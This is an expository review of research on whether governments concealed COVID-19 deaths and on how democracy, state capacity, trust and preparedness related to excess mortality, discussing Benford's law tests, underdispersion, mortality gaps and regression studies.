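A government that hides COVID-19 deaths may still reveal them if it publishes the number of deaths from all causes. Turkey stopped publishing that number, which Neumayer and Plümper attribute to a wish to look safe to tourists. Its statistics agency released the data in 2023, reporting about 436,000 deaths in 2019, 508,000 in 2020 and 566,000 in 2021. Deaths in 2020 and 2021 together were roughly 200,000 higher than if each year had matched 2019, compared with about 82,000 official COVID-19 deaths.

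Every government has a reason to make its record look better. Elected leaders fear losing votes, and autocrats fear protests and coups. Neumayer and Plümper argue that democracies differ mainly in having less opportunity to cheat, because their health agencies collect data independently and journalists can expose false figures.

### Benford's law

Researchers first looked for manipulation in the published numbers themselves. In many naturally occurring sets of numbers, low first digits are much more common than high ones. Benford's law gives the probability that a number begins with the digit d:

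P(d) = log10(1 + 1/d)

About 30.1 percent of the numbers should begin with 1 and only 4.6 percent with 9. For example, if an epidemic's cumulative death toll rises by 10 percent a day, it takes about seven days to go from 100 to 200 but only about one day to go from 900 to 1,000, so more of the daily totals begin with 1. People who invent or trim figures tend to disturb this pattern.

Kapoor, Malani and colleagues (2020), in *Authoritarian Governments Appear to Manipulate COVID Data*, tested figures up to 30 June 2020 against Benford's law, using only periods when the numbers were growing. Reported cases followed the law in all four of the Economist Intelligence Unit's regime types, but reported deaths followed it only in full democracies. Death counts from flawed democracies failed the test, as did those from hybrid and authoritarian regimes, so the result is weaker evidence against autocracies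 than the paper's title implies.

Balashov, Yan and Zhu (2020), in *Who Manipulates Data During Pandemics?*, measured how far the figures from each of 185 countries departed from Benford's law, using data up to 10 June 2020. Reported deaths deviated significantly in between 50 and 71 countries, depending on the measure. The deviations were smaller in more democratic countries, but also in richer countries and those with better health coverage. Because these characteristics overlap so much, Balashov and colleagues tested them one at a time, and their results cannot separate the effect of democracy from that of wealth.

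One advantage of Benford's law in comparing countries is that a country's figures should follow it whether the country defines a COVID-19 death narrowly or broadly, as long as it applies the definition consistently. For the same reason, the test will miss a government that hides deaths by consistently using a very narrow definition. It also cannot show how officials changed the numbers. If they report tolls just over 2,000 as 1,900, they create too many leading 1s, and if they report tolls of 1,000 as 900, they create too few.

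A more basic objection is that most countries' counts span too narrow a range. Neumayer and Plümper note that researchers generally want the largest number to be about 10,000 times the smallest before they use the law to detect fraud. Belarus, with its maximum of 11 deaths a day, falls far short. Samples are also small, averaging only about 40 days of deaths per country in Balashov and colleagues' data. Each day's cumulative total includes all the earlier ones, so 40 totals provide much less evidence than 40 independent numbers. Balashov and colleagues rightly warn against treating the test as proof that a particular government committed fraud.

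### Daily figures that vary too little

Real death counts jump about from day to day. Kobak, in *Underdispersion*, points to countries whose reported numbers barely move for weeks, which may mean that somebody has adjusted them. If deaths occur independently of one another, the variance of the daily count (its average squared distance from the mean) should roughly equal the mean. The test therefore uses a simple ratio:

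dispersion = variance ÷ mean

The variance of honest daily death counts is usually greater than their mean, because outbreaks rise and fall and offices report fewer deaths at weekends. A variance well below the mean is suspicious. If a country averages nine deaths a day, by chance alone it should have more than 11 on about one day in five, and the probability of going 100 days without such a day is less than one in a billion. An early screening of all the countries in the WHO's data found 21 whose figures varied significantly less than chance would predict. Excess mortality had already shown that most of these countries were undercounting heavily.

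Kapoor and colleagues also found smoother figures in autocracies, but their measure of smoothness exaggerates the difference. They took the squared distance of each day's count from a seven-day average and divided it by population. A country with 100 deaths a day will normally have about ten times the variance of one with 10 deaths a day, even if both report honestly. By June 2020 the median full democracy had reported 131 deaths per million people and the median authoritarian country about 9, so the democracies' figures were bound to fluctuate more. Dividing by the mean number of deaths instead of population largely removes this problem.

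Smooth figures can also have innocent explanations, such as a health ministry releasing a backlog of deaths in equal daily portions. Officials who know about the test can add artificial noise to their figures, so the test will mostly catch careless manipulation.

### The mortality gap

Neither test shows how many deaths are missing. Cassan and Van Steenvoort (2021), in *Political regime and COVID 19 death rate*, tried to calculate the number from official counts. They followed 137 countries for about a year after each reached 0.4 cases per 100,000 people. By the end of that period, democracies were reporting 3.7 times as many deaths per person as autocracies. After adjusting for characteristics such as age, income, hospital beds and air pollution, they found no difference between regimes in the first months, but a difference appeared after about 200 days. Adjusting for the strictness of government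 restrictions hardly changed this later difference.

Cassan and Van Steenvoort attribute the later difference to concealment by autocracies, which they estimate hid about 400,000 deaths, or 13 percent of the total at the time. Their estimate treats any difference the model cannot explain as concealment. An autocracy that enforced its quarantine unusually well would therefore look like one that had hidden deaths, because the stringency index measures only the rules, not how well they were enforced. Cassan and Van Steenvoort acknowledge that they may have missed some relevant difference between countries and do not claim to have proved manipulation.

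*Political regime, data transparency, and COVID-19 death cases* (Annaka, 2021) added a direct measure of openness, based on how completely governments supply the economic and social data that the World Bank collects. Across 108 countries, a rise from the 25th to the 75th percentile of transparency was associated with about 36 percent more reported COVID-19 deaths per person by December 2020. Regime type had no significant effect when transparency and other factors were held constant.

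Annaka concludes that false data explain the autocracies' apparent success better than effective policy does. But his model holds the number of confirmed cases constant. If an autocracy saved lives by preventing infections, the model would remove most of that success, because it would appear as fewer cases. The transparency scores also date from 2010, and they measure whether governments report statistics, not whether the statistics are accurate.

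Excess mortality is a better test because researchers can compare it with the official count. Neumayer and Plümper used the WHO's monthly estimates from March 2020 to December 2021. Their more reliable sample covers 93 countries that reported deaths from all causes, and a larger sample of 158 adds countries whose totals the WHO had to model.

To allow for honest causes of a gap, they adjusted for:

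- the rate of confirmed infections, the median age and the share of people fully vaccinated, which affect how many people die of COVID-19 and how full hospitals are
- income per person, as a rough measure of the quality of health care
- the previous month's stringency index, and the month in each hemisphere, because restrictions reduced influenza
- the World Bank's score for government effectiveness, since weak administrations miss deaths unintentionally

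The table gives the estimated difference in monthly deaths per 100,000 people between a country scoring 1 on the Liberal Democracy Index and one scoring 0.

| Measure | 93 countries with reported totals | 158 countries, some with modeled totals |
|---|---|---|
| Official COVID-19 deaths | 4.47 (significant at 10%) | 3.61 (significant at 5%) |
| Excess deaths | −10.66 (significant at 10%) | −5.26 (not significant) |
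| Mortality gap | −15.13 (significant at 1%) | −8.87 (significant at 1%) |

More democratic countries reported more COVID-19 deaths but had smaller mortality gaps. No country scores 0 or 1 on the democracy scale, so the widest comparison is between the most autocratic and most democratic countries in the data, whose mortality gaps differ by 12.7 deaths per 100,000 people a month. In a country of 50 million, that is a difference of about 6,350 uncounted deaths a month. Neumayer and Plümper give a total of 57,150 for the whole period, but at their own monthly rate that covers only nine months.

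The result for the gap is much stronger than the result for excess deaths. Neumayer and Plümper are confident that autocracies had no advantage, and they also claim that democracies had an advantage in excess mortality. The second result is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, and only in the smaller sample.

The three rows are also connected, since the gap is excess deaths minus official ones. The gap is larger in autocracies, and about 70 percent of the difference comes from their higher excess deaths, with only 30 percent from their lower official counts. If autocracies had hidden deaths but otherwise performed as well as democracies, the two groups would have had the same excess mortality. Autocracies may have been concealing worse epidemics, but more of their people may also have died because they could not get treatment for other illnesses, and income is a crude way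 to adjust for that.

The adjustment for infections creates another difficulty because it uses confirmed cases. A government that tests very little will report few infections and few COVID-19 deaths while its excess mortality climbs. The gap between its excess mortality and its reported deaths will seem enormous compared with the gap in other countries with the same number of confirmed cases. Some governments limited testing on purpose and others lacked laboratories, and the effectiveness score may not fully separate the two.

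The finding for the gap held when Neumayer and Plümper replaced the V-Dem index with scores from Freedom House or the Economist Intelligence Unit. With Polity scores, it was significant only at the 10 percent level in the smaller sample and disappeared in the larger one. They also removed each country in turn and recalculated the result to see which countries mattered most. Azerbaijan, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Serbia contributed heavily, so an average across all autocracies is a poor guide to any particular one. Their heavy contribution makes these five countries likely manipulators, though Neumayer and Plümper stress that the method cannot prove intent.

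### Estimating deaths where records are missing

Most African countries and many Asian ones do not publish complete monthly death counts. The three best-known global estimates fill these gaps using data from countries that do. The WHO fits a statistical model that relates excess deaths to factors such as official COVID-19 deaths and the share of tests that come back positive, then uses it to predict excess deaths elsewhere. The Global Burden of Disease study, run from the University of Washington, also measures excess deaths where records exist and looks for characteristics that predict them. *The Economist* trained a machine-learning model on more than 100 indicators.

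For 2020 and 2021, the WHO estimated about 14.9 million excess deaths worldwide, compared with 5.4 million official COVID-19 deaths. The Global Burden of Disease study first estimated 18.2 million and later lowered this to 15.9 million. Estimates can differ even for a country with excellent records. For Japan, the study first estimated about 111,000 excess deaths, while the WHO estimated slightly fewer deaths than normal, mainly because they used different baselines for how many people would have died without a pandemic.

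Using official COVID-19 deaths to predict excess deaths favors governments that hide deaths. Suppose countries with good records typically have 13 excess deaths for every 10 official ones. If a government with 100,000 excess deaths reports only 10,000 from COVID-19, a model that relied on that ratio alone would predict 13,000. Other predictors should raise the estimate, but probably not to 100,000.

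Turkey's figures were modeled this way when Neumayer and Plümper wrote, and they suspect this is why Turkey contributed so little to their result. The same bias may partly explain why the estimated gap shrinks from 15.13 to 8.87 in the larger sample, although that sample also contains different kinds of countries. An autocracy that publishes no honest count of either COVID-19 deaths or total deaths will tend to look better in global estimates than one that falsifies only its COVID-19 count.

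### Elections, opposition and honest counts

In *Regime type and data manipulation* (2024), Wigley combined the three kinds of test for nearly every country. More democratic countries had lower ratios of excess to reported deaths, and their figures followed Benford's law more closely and varied more naturally from day to day. The tests have different weaknesses, so their agreement is better evidence than any one of them alone. Wigley adjusted for poor administration, but it could still contribute to all three results.

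In Wigley's preliminary results, regime type accounted for only about 12 percent of the variation in undercounting that the model could explain, compared with 31 percent for the capacity of the health system. This helps explain why India, despite its free elections, undercounted deaths because of missing tests and incomplete registers.

Wigley then used machine learning to find which features of democracy best predicted honest counts. The strongest predictors were opposition parties that are independent of the government and elections that are free and fair. This fits Sen's argument that rulers behave better when opponents can attack their record. But countries with these features usually also have a free press and independent courts, so the ranking does not show that the press and courts matter less.

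Elections without real competition may even encourage false counts. Sonin and Lamberova found that Russian regions reported fewer COVID-19 deaths as their next parliamentary election approached. The mortality gap was also wider where United Russia, the ruling party, held more seats in the regional parliament. Officials there had a reason to report good news before a vote and little fear that an opponent would expose them.

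### How false figures changed behavior

Hiding deaths can cause more of them, because people take fewer precautions against a danger that seems small. Sonin and Lamberova tested this with the technology company Yandex's index of how much Russians stayed at home. They compared each region with itself over time, after removing changes common to the whole country. People stayed at home more when official COVID-19 deaths rose. They did not respond to excess deaths, which measure the danger better but which most people never saw.

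Sonin and Lamberova conclude that underreporting reduced compliance and so made the epidemic worse. In a summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, they describe the link more cautiously as a correlation. A governor who published higher figures may also have tightened the rules or issued stronger warnings, and either would keep people at home. Still, the result is plausible, because people can respond only to a danger they know about. An autocracy that hides deaths to protect its reputation probably loses some of its supposed advantage in controlling behavior.

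## What cross-national regressions find about regime type and deaths

Researchers who compare official deaths usually find that democracies lost more people than autocracies. Those who compare excess deaths find either that democracies lost fewer or that regime type made little difference. In one of the most detailed analyses, a 2026 preprint, democracies had a clear advantage only among islands.

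All of these researchers use regression, which estimates how much deaths differ between countries one point apart on a democracy index when certain other characteristics, called controls, are held equal. The choice of controls affects the results almost as much as the choice of death count.

### Official deaths

Cepaluni, Dorsch and Branyiczki reported in 2020 that more democratic countries had more deaths per person in the first months of the pandemic, which is the best-known early finding in favor of autocracies. Their follow-up study found the same pattern up to September 2020. In their summary for Transforming Society, they argue that underreporting does not explain the pattern, because it changed little when they added further controls. But adding controls cannot recover deaths that a government never reported. Excess mortality is a more direct check, and Neumayer and Plümper found no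 autocratic advantage when they used it.

The raw relationship between democracy and official deaths was never very strong. By December 2020 the correlation between Annaka's death figures and Polity's democracy scores was 0.38, so democracy could account for about 14 percent of the variation in official deaths. Some of that correlation reflects age. Landman and Smallman-Raynor used stepwise regression, in which software adds one variable at a time and keeps those that significantly improve the prediction. For official deaths, it kept none of V-Dem's five democracy indices. The variables it did keep were the share of people over 65, the stringency index, air connections, and location in Africa or in East Asia and the Pacific, and together they explained 61 percent of the variation.

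Democracy may still have been relevant to official deaths. Rich democracies tend to have old populations, and a stepwise procedure may keep one of two overlapping variables and drop the other more or less by chance. Landman and Smallman-Raynor therefore also used partial least squares, which bundles overlapping variables. A bundle combining wealth, democracy, an old population and an active pandemic response accounted for 47 percent of the variation in official deaths. The data cannot easily separate the effects of these four characteristics.

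Karabulut, Zimmermann and colleagues, in *Democracy and COVID-19 Outcomes*, found a more mixed result using five measures of democracy. More democratic countries had higher infection rates but lower case fatality rates, meaning a smaller share of people with confirmed infections died. Better medical care could explain the lower fatality rates, but so could more testing. Suppose two countries each have 10,000 infections and 50 deaths. If one confirms 5,000 of the infections and the other only 1,000, their case fatality rates are 1 and 5 percent. The first country then appears to have five times as many infections and much better hospitals, even though both had the same number of infections and deaths.

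### Excess deaths in countries with good records

Jain, Clarke and Beaney (2022), in *Association between democratic governance and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared 78 countries that publish data on deaths from all causes. The data covered a median of 18 months from January 2020. They measured democracy using Liberal Democracy Index scores from 2019, which the pandemic could not have affected, and multiplied the scores by 100. They controlled for income, the share of people over 65, the share of women, and a measure of access to essential health services.

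Each additional point of democracy was associated with 2.18 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people (p = 0.004). A gap of 60 points, roughly that between a closed autocracy and a strong democracy, would correspond to a difference of 131 deaths per 100,000, nearly as large as the average of 145 across the 78 countries. Without controls, the estimate was smaller (1.50 per point), probably because the simple comparison does not adjust for age.

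Vaccination explains little of the result. When Jain and colleagues controlled for the share of people with at least one dose, the estimate fell only from 2.18 to 2.05. The result also held when they left out the poorest countries, used the Economist Intelligence Unit's index instead of V-Dem's, or controlled for smoking and heart disease.

They then tested which part of democracy mattered by replacing the overall index with V-Dem's separate scores for electoral, liberal, participatory, egalitarian and deliberative principles. Only the deliberative score, which reflects how far leaders consult widely and give public reasons for their decisions, was significantly associated with fewer deaths (p = 0.02). This would fit Sen's emphasis on public discussion. But if none of the five had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one would still have a p-value of 0.02 or lower about one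 time in ten.

Martín-Martín, Correa and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic quality and excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, also found that more democratic countries had fewer excess deaths. They studied 80 countries during 2020, before most people could get vaccinated. Each additional point on the Economist Intelligence Unit's ten-point democracy index was associated with 222 fewer excess deaths per million people. The controls included income, health spending, age, temperature and the share of overweight adults.

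The association looks less like an effect of elections when the index is split into its five categories. A one-point rise in the electoral category was associated with 76 fewer deaths per million, compared with 203 for the functioning of government and 327 for political culture. Political culture partly reflects how far citizens accept democratic institutions and collective decisions, so it overlaps with trust. The estimate for political participation was not statistically significant.

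Martín-Martín and colleagues' measures of democracy and deaths also have problems. They used the 2020 edition of the index, which deducted points for pandemic restrictions. They also defined excess deaths as deaths above the average of the previous five years. In a country where deaths normally rise by 2 percent a year, this method would show excess deaths of about 6 percent in an ordinary year.

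Both studies cover few dictatorships, because many dictatorships do not publish usable death records. Only six of the 78 countries in Jain and colleagues' study were closed autocracies, and 10 of the 80 in the later study were authoritarian. The results are good evidence that strong democracies had fewer excess deaths than weaker democracies and semi-authoritarian regimes with decent statistics, but much weaker evidence about countries like China.

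### Worldwide estimates

To include more autocracies, researchers have to use modeled estimates of deaths for countries without complete records. When Landman and Smallman-Raynor did this for 155 countries, they found almost no relationship between the Liberal Democracy Index and excess mortality (p = 0.76), although the same index strongly predicted official deaths. Their stepwise regression again kept no democracy index. Excess mortality was lower in richer countries, in countries with more air connections, in Africa, and in East Asia and the Pacific. It was higher where more people were over 65.

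These characteristics explained only 29 percent of the variation in excess deaths, less than half the share that the model for official deaths explained. Part of the reason may be that modeled deaths contain more error. Regime type still had some association with excess mortality, which partial least squares linked to a profile of poor autocracies with weak economic support. A similar profile, poor autocracies with limited pandemic responses, accounted for 68 percent of the variation in the ratio of excess to official deaths, a measure of undercounting.

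The 2026 preprint *Democracy's crisis advantage seems conditional* reaches a different result with later estimates from the same research program, the Global Burden of Disease study. Without controls, more democratic countries had clearly lower excess mortality, and democracy accounted for 27 percent of the variation. The most likely reason for the change is that the preprint uses age-standardized deaths.

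| Study | Sample | Period | Outcome | Controls | Estimate for democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landman and Smallman-Raynor | 155 countries | 2020–21 | Official deaths | None | More deaths (p < 0.001) |
| Landman and Smallman-Raynor | 155 countries | 2020–21 | Excess deaths | None | No clear difference (p = 0.76) |
| Jain and colleagues | 78 countries | January 2020 to mid-2021, varying by country | Excess deaths per 100,000 | Age, sex, income, health coverage | −2.18 per point on a 100-point scale (p = 0.004) |
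| Martín-Martín and colleagues | 80 countries | 2020 | Excess deaths per million | Income, health spending, age, overweight, temperature, globalization | −222 per point on a ten-point scale (p < 0.01) |
| *Democracy's crisis advantage seems conditional* | 163 jurisdictions | 2020–21 | Cube root of age-standardized excess deaths per 100,000 | Income, population, preparedness | −2.16 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.004) |
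| Same | 29 islands | 2020–21 | Same | Same | −5.92 (p = 0.013) |
| Same | 134 non-islands | 2020–21 | Same | Same | −0.47 (p = 0.47) |

An increase of one standard deviation in democracy, a typical difference between countries, corresponds to about 56 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 in Jain and colleagues and 42 fewer in Martín-Martín and colleagues. The preprint's estimate for all jurisdictions is fairly close to these earlier results. It implies about 51 fewer deaths per 100,000 for a country with 193 excess deaths per 100,000, the average outside islands. The estimate for non-islands implies only 12 fewer for the same country, so most of the advantage disappears when islands are excluded.

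### Islands and everywhere else

The preprint counts a jurisdiction as an island if water surrounds it, even if a bridge or tunnel connects it to the mainland. The category includes Haiti, Indonesia and Papua New Guinea as well as Australia, Ireland and the United Kingdom. The preprint measures preparedness with the 2019 Global Health Security Index, which rates countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks.

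The analysis uses the cube root of excess mortality so that a few countries with extremely high death rates do not dominate the results. A logarithm would also shrink the extremes, but unlike a cube root, it is undefined for negative values, which occur in countries such as Iceland, where fewer people died than expected.

To read the coefficients, take a non-island with 193 excess deaths per 100,000, which has a cube root of about 5.78. Raising its Liberal Democracy Index by 0.6, say from 0.2 to 0.8, changes the cube root by 0.6 × −0.47, or about −0.28. The new cube root is 5.50, and cubing it gives about 166 deaths per 100,000:

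(∛193 − 0.6 × 0.47)³ ≈ 166

The fall from 193 to 166 deaths per 100,000 is not statistically significant. The preprint's standard error implies a 95 percent range of 105 to 246 for the 166 figure, so democracy might have prevented many deaths on the mainland or even been associated with more. For an island starting at the same 193, the estimate would be 11, with a range from about zero to 121. This example is only an illustration, because islands averaged 59 deaths per 100,000, not 193.

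An estimate can be significant in one group and not in another even when the two groups barely differ. The preprint therefore tests the difference by adding an interaction term, which lets the effect of democracy vary between islands and non-islands. The effect is 4.51 units more negative on islands (p = 0.009). When the researchers repeated the calculation 163 times, leaving out a different jurisdiction each time, the difference stayed between −5.40 and −3.84. Adding controls for world region changed it only to −4.73.

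These checks make it unlikely that one unusual country produced the result, but a few similar islands could still have done so. New Zealand, Australia and Taiwan are all rich and strongly democratic and had very low mortality through 2021, and removing one at a time leaves the other two in the data. Several poorer islands, such as Haiti and Papua New Guinea, lack complete death registers, so part of the contrast depends on modeled deaths. As in Boyd and colleagues' comparison, the data also omit most Omicron deaths.

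*Flawed data, and hasty Covid-19 conclusions got preparedness wrong* (2026), a blog post summarizing this research, suggests that democracy helped islands because border controls and elimination depend on public consent. This is plausible for New Zealand, but the preprint does not test it. Too few jurisdictions had an explicit strategy for the model to include strategy as a variable. Singapore's low mortality and Britain's high mortality also do not fit this explanation.

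The mainland result is weaker evidence against democracy than it first appears. Without controls, the same 0.6 increase would take a non-island from 193 deaths per 100,000 to about 57, compared with 166 with controls. Most of the apparent benefit therefore overlaps with income and preparedness. Both were strongly associated with lower mortality outside islands, and ten extra points of preparedness would take the same country from 193 to about 149.

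Whether to control for preparedness depends on how democracy affects deaths. If voters push governments to build better health systems, controlling for preparedness removes part of democracy's effect. The researchers left corruption out of the democracy models partly because they regard clean government as one of the ways democracy saves lives. But the preparedness index includes government effectiveness and public confidence in government, so the controls still capture some of the same influence.

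The blog post also claims that low inequality mattered more in non-island countries than on islands, but the evidence for this is weaker. Across 99 non-islands, a ten-point higher Gini coefficient (a standard measure of income inequality from 0 to 100) would raise the example country's deaths from 193 to about 250 per 100,000. The 18 islands with enough data showed no significant relationship, but they are too few to conclude that inequality did not matter there. Unlike the result for democracy, the difference between the two groups was not significant when tested directly.

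Neither Jain and colleagues nor Martín-Martín and colleagues separated islands from other countries, so a few successful island democracies may have enlarged their estimates too. Their different samples and controls could also explain why they found a stronger effect than the preprint found among mainland countries.

### Hybrid regimes

In *How Lower Levels of Corruption in Democracies Prevented COVID Deaths*, a V-Dem Institute working paper, McMann and Tisch (2023) argue that democracies prevented more deaths because corruption undermined their health measures less. They find that corruption did the most damage in hybrid regimes. Officials can defeat a strict quarantine rule by selling exemptions, and a hybrid regime may have enough political competition to make money and favors useful but lack courts or newspapers strong enough to expose the abuse.

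If hybrid regimes did worst, the usual regressions could miss it, because they fit a straight line. Suppose excess deaths average 100 per 100,000 in countries scoring 0.1 on the Liberal Democracy Index, 200 in those scoring 0.45 and 100 in those scoring 0.8. With equal numbers of countries at each level, the best-fitting straight line is flat, and a researcher would report that regime type made no difference. Martín-Martín and colleagues checked for a curved relationship with income but reported no such check for democracy.

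Some extreme cases fit the claim. Armenia had the highest excess mortality in Martín-Martín and colleagues' data, and Bolivia had the highest in Landman and Smallman-Raynor's. The Economist Intelligence Unit classed both as hybrid regimes in 2020. But thousands of Armenian soldiers died in a war with Azerbaijan that autumn, and excess mortality includes war deaths unless researchers remove them.

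Corruption also does not distinguish regime types cleanly. Singapore's government is much less corrupt than those of many democracies. In the preprint's data, democracy and perceived corruption have a correlation of about −0.8, which makes their effects hard to separate. McMann and Tisch's explanation of how corruption weakens a response may be right, but it would not show that holding contested elections while restricting the opposition is itself dangerous.

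### Deaths in neighboring countries

Most regressions treat each country as independent evidence, but viruses cross borders, and neighbors often have similar climates, age structures and attitudes to vaccines. Severe outbreaks in four adjoining countries are therefore weaker evidence about regime type than severe outbreaks in four countries on different continents.

Kim (2025), in *Does Democracy Save Lives?*, deals with this by using a spatial autoregressive model, which predicts each country's excess deaths partly from those of its neighbors. In simplified form:

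excess deaths = ρ × neighbors' average excess deaths + effects of institutions and other factors

The number ρ measures how closely a country's deaths follow its neighbors'. If ρ were 0.3, an extra 100 deaths per 100,000 in each of a country's neighbors would be associated with 30 more per 100,000 in that country. If that country were another's only neighbor, the other country would have 9 more. Kim finds that excess deaths spread this way, to neighbors and to neighbors' neighbors.

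Even with this adjustment, liberal democracy and more firmly institutionalized political systems were each significantly associated with lower excess mortality. Kim's result therefore does not support the idea that regional clustering alone produced the democratic advantage. However, a spatial model cannot separate the effects of infections crossing borders from those of problems that neighbors share, and adjusting for neighbors does not estimate the effect of democracy separately for islands.

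Kim also compared types of democracy and found that deaths were lower in more "centripetal" ones, which include many groups in government but concentrate authority at the national level, as in a unitary state with proportional representation. This fits Stasavage's concern about dispersed power, although Brazil, where governors and courts restrained Bolsonaro, is an obvious exception.

### Economic growth

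After adjusting for income, population and preparedness, the preprint finds that the Liberal Democracy Index did not significantly predict growth in GDP per person in 2020 (p = 0.43) or 2021 (p = 0.32). The same was true when islands and non-islands were analyzed separately. Regime type should have predicted growth if democracies saved lives only by shutting down their economies, or if autocracies protected growth by letting people die. These results show no clear sign of either.

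Before adjustment, more democratic countries grew significantly faster in 2021, by about 4.8 percentage points for a difference of 0.6 on the index. Adjustment reduced this to 2.6 points. In 2020, estimated growth was slightly lower in more democratic countries, so some of their later growth may have been recovery from a deeper fall.

The adjusted estimates are too imprecise to rule out an economic effect of regime type. For the same difference of 0.6, the 95 percent range runs from 5.1 points less growth to 2.2 points more in 2020, and from 2.6 points less to 7.8 points more in 2021. The models explain only 4 to 5 percent of the variation in growth, presumably because they leave out factors like dependence on tourism or oil, which had little to do with regime type.

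## State capacity and trust as rival explanations

In 2020 the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that regime type did not explain which countries did well against COVID-19. In his view, success depended on a capable state, public trust in it and competent leaders. *Covid 19 and the state* (2021) notes that he listed "a competent state apparatus" among the main factors. Both democracies and autocracies can have or lack these advantages.

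If Fukuyama is right, democracies and autocracies with equally capable states and equally trusting publics should have had similar death rates. If democracy itself saved lives, the democracies in that comparison should have had lower rates. Or a capable state may save many lives only under one kind of regime.

Early data seemed to contradict the idea that state capacity helped countries handle the pandemic. The Loop's *Headline data suggests low-income states are coping better with the pandemic* reported that countries with the weakest state institutions had, on average, lower measured rates of infection and death. Undercounting explains most of this difference.

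### How capacity and democracy combine

Knutsen and Kolvani (2022), in *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?*, tested both explanations together in up to 175 countries, using *The Economist*'s estimates of excess deaths through 26 September 2021. They measured democracy with V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index because the Liberal Democracy Index partly measures the rule of law and so overlaps with good administration. They measured state capacity with V-Dem's expert ratings of how far public officials follow the law and treat people impartially, rescaled from 0 (Libya) to 1 (Denmark).

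More capable states tended to report slightly more COVID-19 deaths (a correlation of 0.27) but have fewer excess deaths (−0.22). After adjusting for democracy, income, population, population density, life expectancy and the share of people over 65, going from the lowest to the highest state capacity corresponded to about 323 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people. Democracy made no clear difference. These results support Fukuyama's view so far.

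That model assumes that capacity helps equally under every regime. To relax the assumption, Knutsen and Kolvani added an interaction term, which multiplies the two scores together. With D for democracy and C for capacity, and leaving out the other controls, the model is:

excess deaths = a + bD + cC + d(D × C)

Suppose for simplicity that democracy (D) and state capacity (C) can each be only 0 or 1. Suppose also that autocracies with weak states average 200 deaths per 100,000 people, and that either democracy or a capable state alone lowers this to 180. If the two benefits added up, capable democracies would average 160. If capable democracies average 100 instead, the interaction d is −60, which is the extra reduction from having both.

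In the real data, b is 354, c is 139 and d is −876. The value of 354 applies only to a state with no capacity. For more typical countries, the table compares capacity scores of 0.2 (low) and 0.8 (high), with a weak-state autocracy as the reference. Undercounting here means the mortality gap.

| Country | Excess deaths per 100,000, relative to a weak autocracy | Undercounting per 100,000, relative to a weak autocracy |
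|---|---|---|
| Democracy, weak state | +107 | −43 |
| Autocracy, capable state | −22 | −46 |
| Democracy, capable state | −230 | −219 |

Among capable states, a democracy has 208 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people than an autocracy, and 173 fewer uncounted deaths. Among weak states, a democracy undercounts less but has more deaths. The association between democracy and fewer deaths becomes statistically significant at a capacity of about 0.6, roughly the level of Mexico or Poland. Democracy is associated with significantly more deaths only below about 0.2, the level of Egypt. The association between democracy and less undercounting becomes significant above 0.4.

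These results only partly support Fukuyama. Capacity matters a great deal in democracies, but capable autocracies do barely better than weak ones. The association between capacity and fewer deaths is significant only in countries with a democracy score of at least about 0.35, roughly that of Iraq or Pakistan. Knutsen and Kolvani argue that elections give leaders a reason to prevent deaths and make deaths harder to hide, but that leaders also need officials who can carry out the policy.

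Knutsen and Kolvani acknowledge that *The Economist*'s model includes measures of democracy among its 121 predictors, so where death records are missing, a country's regime type may have influenced its estimated deaths. When they used a different source, which covers only about 80 countries with published figures, greater state capacity was still associated with fewer deaths but no longer with less undercounting.

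Impartiality is also only one part of capacity. China needed a strong state to mobilize grid workers and test whole cities, but that state didn't have to be impartial. The interaction was still very similar with a broader capacity index that combines many indicators. However, few autocracies have impartial administrations, so the estimate for capable autocracies probably depends on a small number of countries. The data also end before China's reopening, which would have made at least one strong autocracy look worse.

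Other research supports the importance of state capacity but is less informative about regime type. In *Governance in Crisis*, Abdel-Motaal and Chun (2025) averaged the World Bank's scores for government effectiveness and regulatory quality. Countries with high scores had lower mortality and wider vaccination, even after adjusting for income and health spending. But many of those countries are also democracies, and adjusting for wealth does not separate capacity from democracy. Abdel-Motaal and Chun also found that well-governed countries closed schools sooner, whereas the 170-country comparison found that effective governments waited longer. The 170-country result is better evidence on this point because Abdel-Motaal and Chun's survival curves do not hold democracy or region constant.

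### Trust in government and in other people

Trust should matter most before people get infected, because it affects whether they stay at home, wear masks and accept vaccines. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2022) covers 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021 and analyzes infection rates separately from the share of infected people who died. Infection rates were lower and vaccination rates were higher in countries where people trusted the government and one another more.

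Separating trust in government from trust between people helps in comparing regimes. Some people in an autocracy will tell a pollster that they trust the government because they are afraid to say otherwise, but they have less reason to lie about whether they trust their neighbors. Trust between people is therefore easier to compare across regimes, though it may partly be a proxy for wealth or honest government.

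Wang (2025), in *Does Government Trust Matter?*, found that higher trust in government was associated with fewer deaths in OECD countries from 2020 to 2022. Since nearly all OECD members are democracies, the difference between democracy and autocracy cannot explain this result. The direction of causation is uncertain, because a government that handles the first year well may earn more trust in the second. Wang's statistical model also assumes that unmeasured differences between countries are unrelated to trust, which is hard to believe for countries as different as Denmark and Mexico.

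It is also unclear whether trust works by making restrictions more effective. Wang found that trust changed the relationship between deaths and mild measures, but did not establish this for strict ones. The earlier test using pre-pandemic surveys likewise found no significant effect of trust on how well strict rules worked. More trusting people may take more precautions whether or not the government requires them.

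Competent leadership is the hardest part of Fukuyama's claim to test, because people usually call leaders competent when things go well. The studies of Bolsonaro's speeches avoid this circularity by looking at how behavior changed after a specific event. They suggest that leaders matter within one regime, but the effect on distancing was about one percentage point, which is too small to explain much of the difference between countries.

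### The dispute over preparedness

The 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first for preparedness and the United Kingdom second. Both then had severe outbreaks. Early studies found that the index predicted little or nothing about COVID-19 outcomes, and in some of them, countries rated as better prepared did worse. Many people concluded that trust, social cohesion and low corruption mattered more than laboratories and emergency plans.

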